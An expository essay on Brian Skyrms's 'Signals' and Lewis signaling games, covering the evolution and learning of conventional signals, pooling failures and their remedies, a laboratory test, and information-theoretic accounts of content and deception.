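# Brian Skyrms's "Signals" (2010) and Lewis signaling games

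## Lewis's signaling game and the simplest case, in which meaning always emerges

Lewis signaling games are models, used in philosophy and game theory, of how signals can acquire meaning among individuals without a prior language in which to agree on it. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in 1969. Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, built his book *Signals: Evolution, Learning, and Information* (2010) on them. He replaced Lewis's rational players with evolving populations and with individuals who learn by trial and error. Paternotte sorts most of the book's fourteen short chapters into groups on evolution, learning and networks in a review of *Signals*, after an opening on signals in nature and the information they carry.

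Most people would accept that words mean what they do by convention, but it is hard to explain how the conventions began. If a convention is an agreement, the first speakers needed a language in which to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1921 joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to settle the word for a cow. W. V. Quine later used the same circularity to argue that talk of linguistic conventions explains nothing. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), answered that a convention needs no agreement. On his account it is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, and the left would work as well. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where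 the telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes, residents came to expect that the original caller would call back while the other waited.

### The game

Lewis treats communication as a coordination problem. Nature picks a state of the world at random. A sender sees the state and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get a payoff of 1; otherwise both get 0. A game with N states, N signals and N acts is called an N×N×N game.

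Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate the game with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere, who has to place the defenses, can see only the lanterns in the belfry. They can use one lantern for land and two for sea, or one for sea and two for land. If the sexton follows the first code and Revere the second, the militia prepares for the wrong attack every time.

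A sender's strategy, s, assigns a signal to every state, and a receiver's strategy, r, assigns an act to every signal. In state j, the receiver therefore does r(s(j)). The expected payoff is the total probability of the states in which that act is right.

The labels on the signals therefore make no difference. If the sender applies any permutation p to the signals, sending p(s(j)) instead of s(j), and the receiver undoes p before acting as before, the same act follows in every state and the payoff is unchanged. In a 2008 draft of *Signals*, Skyrms takes this symmetry to be what makes meaning in the game purely conventional. No signal suits a state better than any other, and the players may have thoughts or intentions that the signals express, but the game doesn't require them to.

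In Lewis's terms, a signaling system is a pair of strategies under which the act always fits the state. An N×N×N game has one for each way of pairing signals with states, so two when N is 2 and six when N is 3. Signaling systems are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. The game also has worse equilibria, such as pooling equilibria, where the sender's choice of signal does not depend on the state and the receiver's act does not depend on the signal. In a three-state example from Skyrms's *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008), the sender always sends signal 1, and the receiver always does the act that suits the most probable state. The receiver can do no better because the signal carries no information, and the sender has no reason to change because the receiver ignores the signal.

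Signaling systems are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. Each signal stands for one state, so a sender who changes the signal for a state brings about the wrong act there, and a receiver who changes the response to a signal loses the payoff in the state it stands for. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender can switch to another signal, or the receiver can plan a new response to a signal that never arrives, without losing anything. Huttegger (2007) points out in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that signaling systems are the only strict equilibria of an N×N×N game in which each player follows a single fixed strategy.

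### Lewis's reasoners and Skyrms's populations

Lewis used rational choice theory to explain why players stay in a signaling system and how they reach one when several are equally good. They stay because the game and their rationality are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. They reach a system because one option is salient, meaning that it stands out to all of them, and success then sets a precedent. Lewis's example of a salient signal is a scarecrow sunk up to its chest in quicksand, left to warn whoever comes next.

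Skyrms objected to both halves. Common knowledge of this kind is a lot to assume before anyone can communicate, and assuming it may presuppose the very understanding that needs an explanation. Salience doesn't help in the hard case, where nothing stands out. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for someone who already takes it to represent a person, so the explanation presupposes a little meaning. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden defended Lewis in 2003, arguing that he did not simply assume common knowledge but tried to derive it from shared background information and shared habits of inductive reasoning. Huttegger asks in reply where players get their reasons to believe that they share those.

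I think the objection leaves Lewis's definition intact for people who can already reason about one another.

It counts more against using such people to explain the first signals, and an account that begins with them cannot cover bees or bacteria, which also signal.

### Evolution with two states

Skyrms's alternative is a large population whose members follow fixed strategies and do not deliberate at all. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. The standard model of this is the replicator dynamics:

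dx/dt = x (W − W̄)

Here x is the share of the population that uses a given strategy, W is the strategy's average payoff against the current population, and W̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below.

In the 2×2×2 game with equally likely states, suppose that separate populations of senders and receivers already use signals to tell states apart. Senders of type s1 send signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, and those of type s2 do the reverse. Receivers of type r1 answer signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2, and those of type r2 do the reverse. Let p be the share of s1 among senders and q the share of r1 among receivers. Then s1 earns q, s2 earns 1 − q, and the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1), with the matching equation for q. So s1 spreads whenever more than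 half of the receivers use r1, and r1 spreads whenever more than half of the senders use s1. If p + q is above 1, the populations end at the signaling system (s1, r1); if it is below 1, they end at (s2, r2). They reach neither only if p + q is exactly 1. A symmetric model thus produces an asymmetric outcome, without anyone needing a reason to prefer one code.

That version makes things too easy, as Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, the fifth chapter of the published book, concedes, because everyone in it already treats states and signals as important. The full game also includes senders who always send signal 1 (s3) or always signal 2 (s4), and receivers who always do act 1 (r3) or always act 2 (r4). Both players earn the following:

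| Receiver's strategy | Sender s1 | Sender s2 | Sender s3 | Sender s4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 (signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r2 (signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r3 (always act 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r4 (always act 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every payoff outside the top left corner is 1/2, because an act that does not depend on the state is right in one of the two equally likely states.

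Suppose there is a single population whose members act as sender half the time and as receiver the other half. A strategy then has a sender's part and a receiver's part, so there are 16 strategies. In a population of poolers, everyone averages 1/2. Suppose a small share e then become signalers, all using (s1, r1). A signaler earns 1/2 against a pooler and 1 against another signaler, so signalers average 1/2 + e/2 while poolers still average 1/2. When signalers are 1% of the population, their advantage is only 0.005, so they spread slowly at first. The advantage grows with their share, and by the time they make up half the population they average 0.75.

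Some newcomers may instead use the opposite code, (s2, r2), and the two kinds of signaler earn 0 when they meet. If the first kind exceeds the second by a share d of the population, the first earns 1/2 + d/2 on average and the second 1/2 − d/2, so the more common code increases its lead. With exactly equal shares, neither kind has an advantage over the poolers, but the slightest imbalance gives the more common code an advantage.

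### Evolutionary stability and the "moral certainty" of meaning

Biologists have a test, proposed by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, for whether a population can resist newcomers of this sort. W(a|b) is the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, either s does better against itself than m does against s, so that W(s|s) > W(m|s), or the two do equally well against s but s does better against m than m does against itself, so that W(s|s) = W(m|s) and W(s|m) > W(m|m).

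A signaling system passes at the first step because it earns 1 against itself, and in the 2×2×2 game no other strategy earns more than 3/4 against it. Pooling ties with a signaling system at the first step, since both earn 1/2 against pooling. It fails at the second because signalers earn 1 with each other, while poolers earn only 1/2 with signalers. Huttegger reports that Wärneryd showed in 1993 that, in these games generally, the evolutionarily stable strategies are exactly the signaling systems.

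Against this background, Skyrms wrote in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". Jacob Bernoulli used the phrase "moral certainty" for a probability imperceptibly close to certainty. Skyrms had the uniqueness result and had simulated the two-signal game. But evolutionary stability concerns what happens after a population reaches a signaling system, and a population might in principle circle forever or settle somewhere else.

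Huttegger closed that gap for the 2×2×2 game with equally likely states. In the single-population model, the starting points from which the replicator dynamics do not lead to a signaling system have measure zero, so a starting point picked at random will almost surely lead to one. In Skyrms's outline of the reasoning, average payoff rises along every path, so the population cannot cycle and must approach an equilibrium. Every equilibrium other than a signaling system is unstable. The result also holds with two populations. The 1996 claim was therefore right for this game, although Skyrms later acknowledged that it failed for others.

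### Learning with urns

Skyrms also wanted to know whether two individuals could arrive at a signaling system within their own lifetimes through a very simple kind of learning. He used the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law, by which a learner chooses each option with probability proportional to the rewards that option has brought so far. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, note that to follow this rule, learners need little beyond a good memory of their own past and a wish for better payoffs. They don't need to know that they are playing a game with someone else.

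One could apply the rule to whole strategies, but then the modeler has already done some of the learners' work by combining their choices into plans. In the harder version, reinforcement applies to single choices. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B for the two signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2 for the two acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, the receiver draws one from the urn for the signal sent, and both put their balls back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind drawn to the same urn. After a failure, they change nothing.

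Suppose nature picks state 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2, which happens a quarter of the time in state 2 on the first round. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, so the chance of sending A in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the chance that the receiver answers A with act 2. The next time state 2 comes up, the pair succeeds with probability 11/18, or about 0.61. In state 1, their chance of success falls from 1/2 to 5/12, because the receiver now tends to answer A with the wrong act for that state. This drop helps a code form, because a success in state 1 is now more likely to come through B (1/4) than through A (1/6). The sender's urn for state 1 therefore tends to fill with B balls, although nobody has decided that B should mean state 1.

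Each success changes the probabilities less as the urns fill. In an urn with 50 balls of each kind, one more ball moves the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.505. Early luck could therefore conceivably leave the players stuck with a poor habit, but Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that this does not happen in this game. If nature chooses between the states by fair and independent coin flips, the proportion of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability one, and the players' choices converge to one of the two signaling systems. The theorem covers only the long run and does not give the number of rounds needed.

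Their proof starts from a simplification. Every success adds matching balls on the two sides, so four counts describe the whole process: those for A in state 1, B in state 1, A in state 2 and B in state 2. Write x1A, x1B, x2A and x2B for these counts as shares of their total. Because each new ball shifts the shares less than the one before, their path comes to resemble the solution of a differential equation that gives the average direction of change. That equation has the two signaling systems as rest points, along with a whole surface of others, on which

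Q = x1A·x2B − x1B·x2A = 0

On that surface the sender's two urns hold A and B balls in the same ratio, so the signal carries no information about the state. But the surface is unstable, because once Q is positive or negative, it moves further from zero on average. After the success described above, the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 1, which makes Q negative and favors the code in which A goes with state 2. Random draws can still reverse the sign, but they also keep the learners from settling on the surface permanently. Since the urns start out symmetric, each code emerges with probability 1/2. Argiento and colleagues note that other starting contents would change those odds, but that the players would still end up with one code or the other.

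## Why signaling can fail to emerge: results up to the 2010 book and after

The results for the 2×2×2 game depend on there being only two states and on both being equally likely. If either condition fails, some populations settle on signals that carry less information than they could, or none. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, credit the main findings to Huttegger's 2007 paper and to a 2008 paper by Christina Pawlowitsch, who reached them independently.

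### Unequal states

Suppose that state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who ignores the signals and always does act 1 then earns 0.9. Skyrms pairs a population of such receivers with senders of whom half always send signal 1 and half always send signal 2. A few new senders whose signals distinguish the states earn the same as everyone else, since the receivers ignore signals. But new receivers who heed the signals average only 0.5, because they answer half of the senders with act 1, which is right 90% of the time, and the other half with act 2, which is right 10% of the time.

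When the states are equally likely, a receiver who ignores the signals also averages only 0.5, so they lose nothing by listening. In general, let p be the probability of the more common state, and suppose a share e of the senders use a code while the rest stay evenly divided between the two signals. Receivers who follow the code average 1/2 + e/2, which is more than p, the average from ignoring the signals, only if e is above 2p − 1. In the 90/10 case, over 80% of the senders would have to use the code for a receiver to do better by listening.

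The even division matters because pooling is unstable when all senders use the same signal. If every sender always sends signal 1, receivers can start answering signal 2 with act 2 without lowering their payoff, and they gain as soon as a few senders use signal 2 for state 2. The pooling equilibria therefore form a line with unstable ends, running from "everyone sends signal 1" to "everyone sends signal 2". Evolution can still come to rest at points in between.

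Pooling becomes more likely as the states become more unequal in probability, but the payoff lost to it shrinks, from 0.4 per round when the probabilities are 60% and 40% to 0.1 when they are 90% and 10%. These figures assume that success has the same payoff in both states, which may not hold when the rare state is the presence of a predator and missing it is very harmful. If the payoff for the right act in the 10% state were nine times that in the other, the two states would contribute equally to the expected payoff, and signaling would again almost surely evolve.

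### Partial pooling with three states

The second failure occurs even when all states are equally likely. In the 3×3×3 game, suppose that the players behave as follows, where x and y are probabilities, or shares of a population:

| State | Signal sent | Act done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Signal 1 | Act 1 with probability y, act 2 with probability 1 − y |
| 2 | Signal 1 | Act 1 with probability y, act 2 with probability 1 − y |
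| 3 | Signal 2 with probability x, signal 3 with probability 1 − x | Act 3 |

Signal 1 is a bottleneck because it stands for two states, while signals 2 and 3 are synonyms. The players always succeed in state 3. In states 1 and 2 they succeed with probabilities y and 1 − y, so their average payoff is 2/3 whatever y is, compared with 1/3 for total pooling and 1 for a signaling system. Every combination of x and y is an equilibrium, so these partial pooling equilibria fill a square.

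It seems easy for the players to escape by using signal 3 for state 2 instead of state 3. Whether newcomers can bring this about depends on where in the square the population is. At the corner where x and y are both 1, nobody sends signal 3 or does act 2. New senders who use signal 3 for state 2 lose nothing, because the old receivers always get state 2 wrong. New receivers who answer signal 3 with act 2 also lose nothing, because the old senders never send it. When the two kinds of newcomer meet, they earn 1, so they spread. The other three corners are unstable in the same way, though each leads to a different signaling system.

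Inside the square, both changes lower the payoff. The old receivers sometimes get state 2 right when they hear signal 1, and a sender who switches to signal 3 loses those successes, earning (1 + y)/3 instead of 2/3. The old senders sometimes use signal 3 for state 3, so a receiver who takes it to mean state 2 earns only (1 + x)/3. With x and y at 1/2, each newcomer earns 1/2. When newcomers are few, they rarely meet one another, so they die out. Populations that start close enough to the interior of the square end up in it.

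Kevin Zollman simulated the replicator dynamics in discrete generations from random starting points, and the results appeared in joint work with Huttegger, Skyrms and Rory Smead. Partial pooling occurred in 4.7% of the trials, total pooling in none, and a signaling system in the rest.

Partial pooling can be much worse in larger games. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe a pattern in which the sender uses all but one of the signals for a single state and the remaining signal for all the other states. With N states, the players succeed in only two of them on average, so their payoff is 2/N, which is 2/3 with three states but 1/5 with ten. Some populations that start near these patterns converge to them.

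### Mutation and assortment

All the points on the line or square have the same payoff, so selection does not move a population from one to another. A weak additional force can therefore determine the outcome. Huttegger points out that neutral drift, meaning random change among equally successful strategies, can destabilize partial communication but not a signaling system.

Mutation is another such force. In the replicator-mutator dynamics, most offspring copy their parent's strategy, but a small fraction take up a strategy at random. If receivers ignore the signals, selection favors no sender strategy over another, and mutation evens out their numbers, so the line of pooling equilibria in the 2×2×2 game shrinks to one point. Signaling almost always evolves if that point is unstable, and sometimes fails to evolve if it is stable.

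Let ε be the senders' mutation rate and δ the receivers', both small. Linearizing the equations near the pooling point shows that it is unstable when

δ/ε > 4(2p − 1)² / (1 + (2p − 1)²)

With equal mutation rates, the switch comes at p ≈ 0.789, consistent with the range of 0.78 to 0.79 that Skyrms reports from Hofbauer and Huttegger's analysis. Mutation therefore leads to signaling when the two states have probabilities of 75% and 25%, but does not guarantee it when they have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The right-hand side stays below 2 as long as the rarer state is possible, so signaling emerges at any such p if receivers mutate twice as often as senders. Skyrms adds that nothing ensures such favorable rates.

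The evidence for the 3×3×3 game is encouraging but less complete. Simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1% always ended close to a signaling system. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) gives part of a proof by locating equilibria that survive near the partial pooling squares when mutation is added and showing that they are unstable. A numerical search supports the conjecture that there are no others.

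Skyrms's other remedy is assortment, a tendency to meet one's own type. It is a long-standing explanation for how altruism can evolve, since altruists do well if they mostly meet altruists. In the version Skyrms uses, a member of a type with population share s meets its own type with probability s + a(1 − s), where a runs from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (only one's own type).

Suppose that in a single population in a 20/80 world, everyone always does the act for the common state, while half always send one signal and half always send the other. These poolers earn 0.8. A rare signaler earns 1 with another signaler and an average of 0.65 with a pooler, since it earns 0.8 when sending and 0.5 when receiving. If a is the probability that a rare signaler meets another signaler, signalers can spread when a + 0.65(1 − a) is above 0.8, which requires a to exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. Skyrms puts the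 threshold at about 0.45. Some degree of assortment is always enough unless one state is certain, but the degree required here is high, and in a 10/90 world it rises to two-thirds. The calculation doesn't show whether neighborhoods or social networks produce that much correlation.

Even with these remedies, Skyrms withdrew his 1996 claim. He concludes in the chapter that evolution does not guarantee a signaling system, and writes of his earlier claim, "I was wrong." He still holds that signaling can often emerge spontaneously.

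### What trial-and-error learners settle on

Urn learners in the 2×2×2 game always find a signaling system eventually. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, with one act for each state. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges with probability one, but not necessarily to the maximum.

Where the learners can end up can be described by a graph in which a line joins a state and a signal whenever the players go on succeeding with that pairing forever. The lines divide the states and signals into connected groups. Hu and colleagues' condition is that every state and signal has at least one line and that each group contains just one state or just one signal, so a group may have synonyms or a bottleneck, but not both. They proved that every graph that meets this condition has a positive probability of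 being the final one.

Each group contributes one state's worth of success, so the long-run payoff is the number of groups divided by the number of states. With two states and two signals, only the two signaling systems satisfy the condition, which agrees with the earlier theorem. With three of each, nine other patterns also satisfy it. In one of these, the partial pooling described above, states 1 and 2 form a group with signal 1, and state 3 forms another with signals 2 and 3. With two groups and three states, the payoff is 2/3. Learners who start with one ball of each kind can therefore get stuck in this pattern permanently.

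The theorem does not say how likely this is. Jeffrey Barrett estimated the probabilities by simulation in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006). Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, give the results for 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, counting a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8:

| States, signals and acts | Share of runs that failed |
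| --- | --- |
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

The failed runs approached success rates of about 2/3 with three states and 3/4 with four, as one would expect if a single pair of states had merged. With eight states, most of the failures still had success rates above 0.75. So as the game grows, most runs fall short of perfect signaling, but the learners still communicate a good deal. Barrett and Zollman note that failure is much less common when the starting weights are small compared with the rewards, apparently because the learners then explore more widely at first.

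### Forgetting and inventing signals

Urn learners never lose a ball, so an early habit that worked half the time never stops influencing their choices. Barrett and Zollman tried several ways of letting learners forget. The simplest adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. In the eight-state game, this raised the share of runs with a success rate above roughly 0.875, the highest band, from 40.6% to 88.8%.

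Another of their rules, taken from psychology, shrinks all past weights by a fixed fraction each round and compares each payoff with what the learner has come to expect. They tested it on a hard case, a three-state game in which the states have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When the weights shrank by 0.1% a round, 36.4% of runs failed to reach a success rate of 93%. At 1% a round, no run failed, and the average success rate was 98.6%. At 30%, again no run failed, but the average fell to 93.7% because learners who forget that quickly also forget some of what works.

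Under win-stay/lose-randomize, the most forgetful rule, players remember only the last result for a given state or signal. They repeat what worked and choose at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that the probability that such players reach a signaling system tends to 1. The proof covers any equal number of states, signals and acts, and any nonzero state probabilities, however unequal. If two states share a signal, the receiver must get at least one of them wrong, and the sender may then pick an unused signal for that state by chance. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver's remaining mistakes can disappear one at a time in the same way. The players stop changing only when they reach a signaling system, because every other arrangement produces failures.

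That guarantee assumes that players make no errors. A single misheard signal can lead both players to abandon a code that works, and their new choices cause further failures. Learners with longer memories are less easily disrupted by such errors. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer proves convergence to perfect signaling for a different kind of reinforcement learning, which breaks each choice into a sequence of two-way decisions.

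Skyrms also drops the assumption that the number of signals is fixed. In the book's model of invention, each of the sender's urns contains one black ball. Drawing it makes the sender try a new signal, and the receiver, who has no experience with that signal, picks an act at random. If the act is right, both players reinforce what they did and keep the signal; otherwise they drop it. The black ball is never reinforced, so invention becomes rarer as the urns fill. But an urn gains at most one ball a round, so the chance of drawing the black ball falls too slowly for invention ever to stop.

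In *Inventing new signals*, Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012) relate the rule to the Hoppe–Pólya urn, a standard probability model in which new colors keep appearing. They report that invention helps learners avoid both pooling and partial pooling. The three-state case suggests that this is because a new signal has no established use, whereas a sender who tries signal 3 for state 2 faces receivers who already take it to mean state 3.

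According to *Learning to signal in a dynamic world*, reinforcement learning often produces efficient systems with more signals than they need. Adding forgetting to a model in which agents invent new signals frequently removes the excess. With or without forgetting, however, agents don't learn to signal if the right act for each state keeps changing.

### A test with people

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested these predictions with students at the University of California, Irvine. They ran 20 sessions with 12 participants each, six as senders and six as receivers. In each of 60 rounds, the computer randomly paired senders with receivers for a Lewis signaling game. The states were symbols shown on the sender's screen, and the receiver had to guess the symbol. The experimenters picked keyboard characters with no natural order or obvious association, and did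 not tell participants how likely each symbol was. Participants learned only how their own pair had done. Each received $7 for attending, plus $4 for a success or $1 for a failure in each of two randomly selected rounds per game.

| Game | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two states, 50/50 | 4 | All came close to a signaling system, most participants by round 30 |
| Two states, 70/30 | 8 | 7 reached or came close to a signaling system, 1 pooled |
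| Two states, 90/10 | 8 | 4 failed to reach a signaling system |
| Three equally likely states | 10 | 3 reached a signaling system, 7 did not |

As the theory predicts, signaling in the two-state games failed more often when the states' probabilities were more unequal. But only one of the four failures in the 90/10 runs was a clear pooling equilibrium. Two others resembled pooling, and in the fourth the receivers responded to signals that carried little information. Senders also saw the rare symbol only about six times in 60 rounds, so they had few chances to learn a signal for it.

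None of the three-state groups settled into partial pooling, but the experiment was probably too short to show whether people would, since success was still rising at round 60. In Bruner and colleagues' simulations of urn learners in the same setup, success reached 95% of the maximum after an average of 6,789 rounds with two equally likely states and 43,993 with three. People were far quicker, perhaps because they already use language and expect signals to mean something. That experience also makes them an imperfect stand-in for creatures that have never signaled.

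### The objection that there are too many remedies

In a review of *Signals*, Paternotte objects that the book offers many partial remedies but little guidance on how they combine. If signaling fails in a new setting, a modeler can add invention; if invention produces too many signals, they can add forgetting and adjust its strength. With enough mechanisms and parameters, some combination will produce signaling almost anywhere, so its success explains less.

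In defense, Skyrms appeals to robustness. If signaling emerges across many models and a wide range of parameters, the explanation does not depend on knowing exactly which model is right. Paternotte considers this reasonable while evidence is scarce, but calls it "a second-best strategy". Once experiments have established the parameters for a real learner, results at other values no longer matter.

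The remedies also have more in common than the objection implies. Mutation, forgetting and invention all keep some behavior varying after a population or a pair of learners would otherwise have settled. This variation is often enough to move the players out of partial pooling, because partial pooling is not a strict equilibrium. Assortment instead lets rare signalers meet one another.

But robustness has to include changes that make signaling harder. In *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, Brusse and Bruner (2017) gave receivers a safe third act with the same payoff in every state. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had raised this possibility with the example of a hedgehog that rolls into a ball whatever the threat. In the 2×2×2 game with equally likely states, some populations no longer reached a signaling system once the safe act's payoff exceeded 0.5, the expected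 payoff from guessing.

Brusse and Bruner also let senders and receivers evolve at different speeds. Signaling became more likely when receivers evolved more slowly, because senders then had time to adopt the code that best suited the existing mix of receivers before those receivers came to ignore signals. When senders evolved more slowly, more populations ended up pooling, especially if one state was much more common than the other.

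## What a signal says: the book's measure of information and the dispute over deception

Payoffs show how well a sender and a receiver coordinate, but not what information a particular signal carries. To measure that, Skyrms used information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The philosopher Fred Dretske had already based an account of meaning on information theory in 1981. In Skyrms's account, a signal carries information about a state if it changes the probability of that state.

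### Quantity and content

For a signal M and a state S, Skyrms takes the logarithm

log₂ [P(S given M) / P(S)]

This logarithm is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and 0 if it makes no difference. A value of 1 means the signal doubles the probability. The signal's informational content is the list of these logarithms, one per state. Its quantity of information, in bits, is their average, with each state weighted by its probability given the signal. Freeborn (2025) points out in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* that this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

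Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses signal 1 for states 1 and 2 and signal 2 for state 3. Signal 1 raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and log₂ 1.5 is 0.585. Signal 2 raises the probability of state 3 from 1/3 to 1, and log₂ 3 is 1.585.

| Signal | Content: state 1 | Content: state 2 | Content: state 3 | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
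| Signal 1 | 0.585 | 0.585 | −∞ | 0.585 bits |
| Signal 2 | −∞ | −∞ | 1.585 | 1.585 bits |

The entry −∞ marks a state that the signal rules out, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Such a state has no weight in the average. The sender uses signal 1 two-thirds of the time, so the signals carry 0.918 bits on average. They would carry 1.585 bits if each state had its own signal.

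Philosophers usually take the content of a statement to be a proposition, which can be thought of as the set of possibilities the statement leaves open. Skyrms gets propositions as a special case of informational content by joining with "or" all the states that a signal does not rule out. Signal 1, which leaves open only states 1 and 2, has the content "state 1 or state 2". A signal that shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out has informational content but expresses no proposition. In *The flow of information in signaling games* (2010), Skyrms therefore calls informational content a generalization of propositional content.

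The measure also shows information building up as players learn. Urn learners in the 2×2×2 game start with signals that carry no information. If their first success comes from sending A in state 2, A then raises the probability of state 2 from 1/2 to 4/7, so it carries about 0.015 bits. Once they reach a signaling system, each signal carries 1 bit.

Signals also carry information about acts. Skyrms defines this information in the same way, by comparing the probability of each act with and without the signal. A signal can carry different amounts of information about the state and the act. If a sender has a perfect code for two equally likely states but the receiver always does act 1, each signal carries 1 bit about the state and none about the act.

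### Information without success or falsehood

Now suppose the receiver does respond to the signals but always chooses the wrong act. Each signal still carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, the most possible in this game, yet the players never succeed. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, stress that information about states depends only on how likely the states are and what the sender does in each, so the receiver's response doesn't affect it.

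A related difficulty is that signals can never be false on Skyrms's account, as Birch (2014) shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. A signal's content excludes a state only if the sender never uses the signal in that state. For the content to be false, the sender would have to use the signal in a state that the content excludes, which is a contradiction.

Philosophers call this the problem of error. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and they occasionally give it on seeing a cheetah. On Skyrms's account, the call leaves both animals possible, so its content includes "leopard or cheetah" and is true either way, although one would like to call its use for a cheetah a mistake.

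An obvious remedy is to ignore small probabilities and let a signal exclude any state that it makes less than, say, 1% likely. Birch rejects this for reasons that go back to Dretske. If a probability of 99% were enough for a signal to carry a piece of information, a signal might carry two pieces separately without carrying both together, since the probability that both are true can be lower than 99%.

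The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, from the non-natural meaning of words, which can be used to say something false. In a draft of the book, Skyrms treats conventional meaning as a kind of natural meaning that evolution and learning create. He was not trying to reproduce every feature of language, but animals seem to deceive one another, and he needed a way to describe deception without false propositions.

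### Half-truths and Kant

Skyrms's solution was to say that a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. If the sender systematically sends such signals and benefits at the receiver's expense, Skyrms calls it deception. This definition doesn't require intentions, so it can apply to insects and bacteria.

His main example is a game with three equally likely states in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

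| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender wants act 3 in states 1 and 2, while the receiver would rather know which of the two states holds and do the matching act. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both states and signal 2 for state 3, as in the worked example. After signal 1, the receiver expects a payoff of 5 from act 1 or act 2 and 8 from act 3, so it chooses act 3. After signal 2, it chooses act 2. This is an equilibrium because the sender gets 10 in every state and the receiver is responding as well as possible to each signal.

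When state 1 is the true state, signal 1 raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender earns 10 and the receiver earns 8, whereas if the receiver knew the true state, the sender would earn 2 and the receiver 10. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and the same holds in state 2.

Immanuel Kant claimed that universal deception is impossible, and other philosophers replied that the idea contains no logical contradiction. Skyrms went further and argued that universal deception can be an equilibrium, using a modified game in which every signal misinforms. One such game has four equally likely states in two pairs, each with its own compromise act and payoffs like those of states 1 and 2 above. If the sender uses one signal per pair, every signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/4 to 1/2, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

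Skyrms calls such signals half-truths. Paternotte objects that half-truths are not completely deceptive, and that defining deception without intentions weakens the answer to Kant. Kant was concerned with people who assert what they believe to be false, and nobody in this game does that.

### When is a signal misleading?

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2017), Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that deception consists in sending a misleading signal that benefits the sender, but they argue that Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under Skyrms's test, you have been misled because the probability rose for a cup that is also empty, even though you have only learned something true. Signal 1 in Skyrms's game changes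 the probabilities in the same way.

The test also gives odd results when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose that state 1 holds and the three states start out equally likely. Evidence that raises states 1 and 2 to 2/5 each and lowers state 3 to 1/5 counts as misleading because state 2 becomes more probable. Further evidence that raises state 1 to 1/2 and puts the other two at 1/4 each also counts as misleading because state 3 becomes more probable. Yet together, the two pieces of evidence make the true state more probable and both false states less probable.

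Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but lifting the empty cup improves it on all the proposed measures. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Lifting the cup reduces the score from 0.67 to 0.5. Skyrms's reply to Kant fails on this account because every signal in it makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

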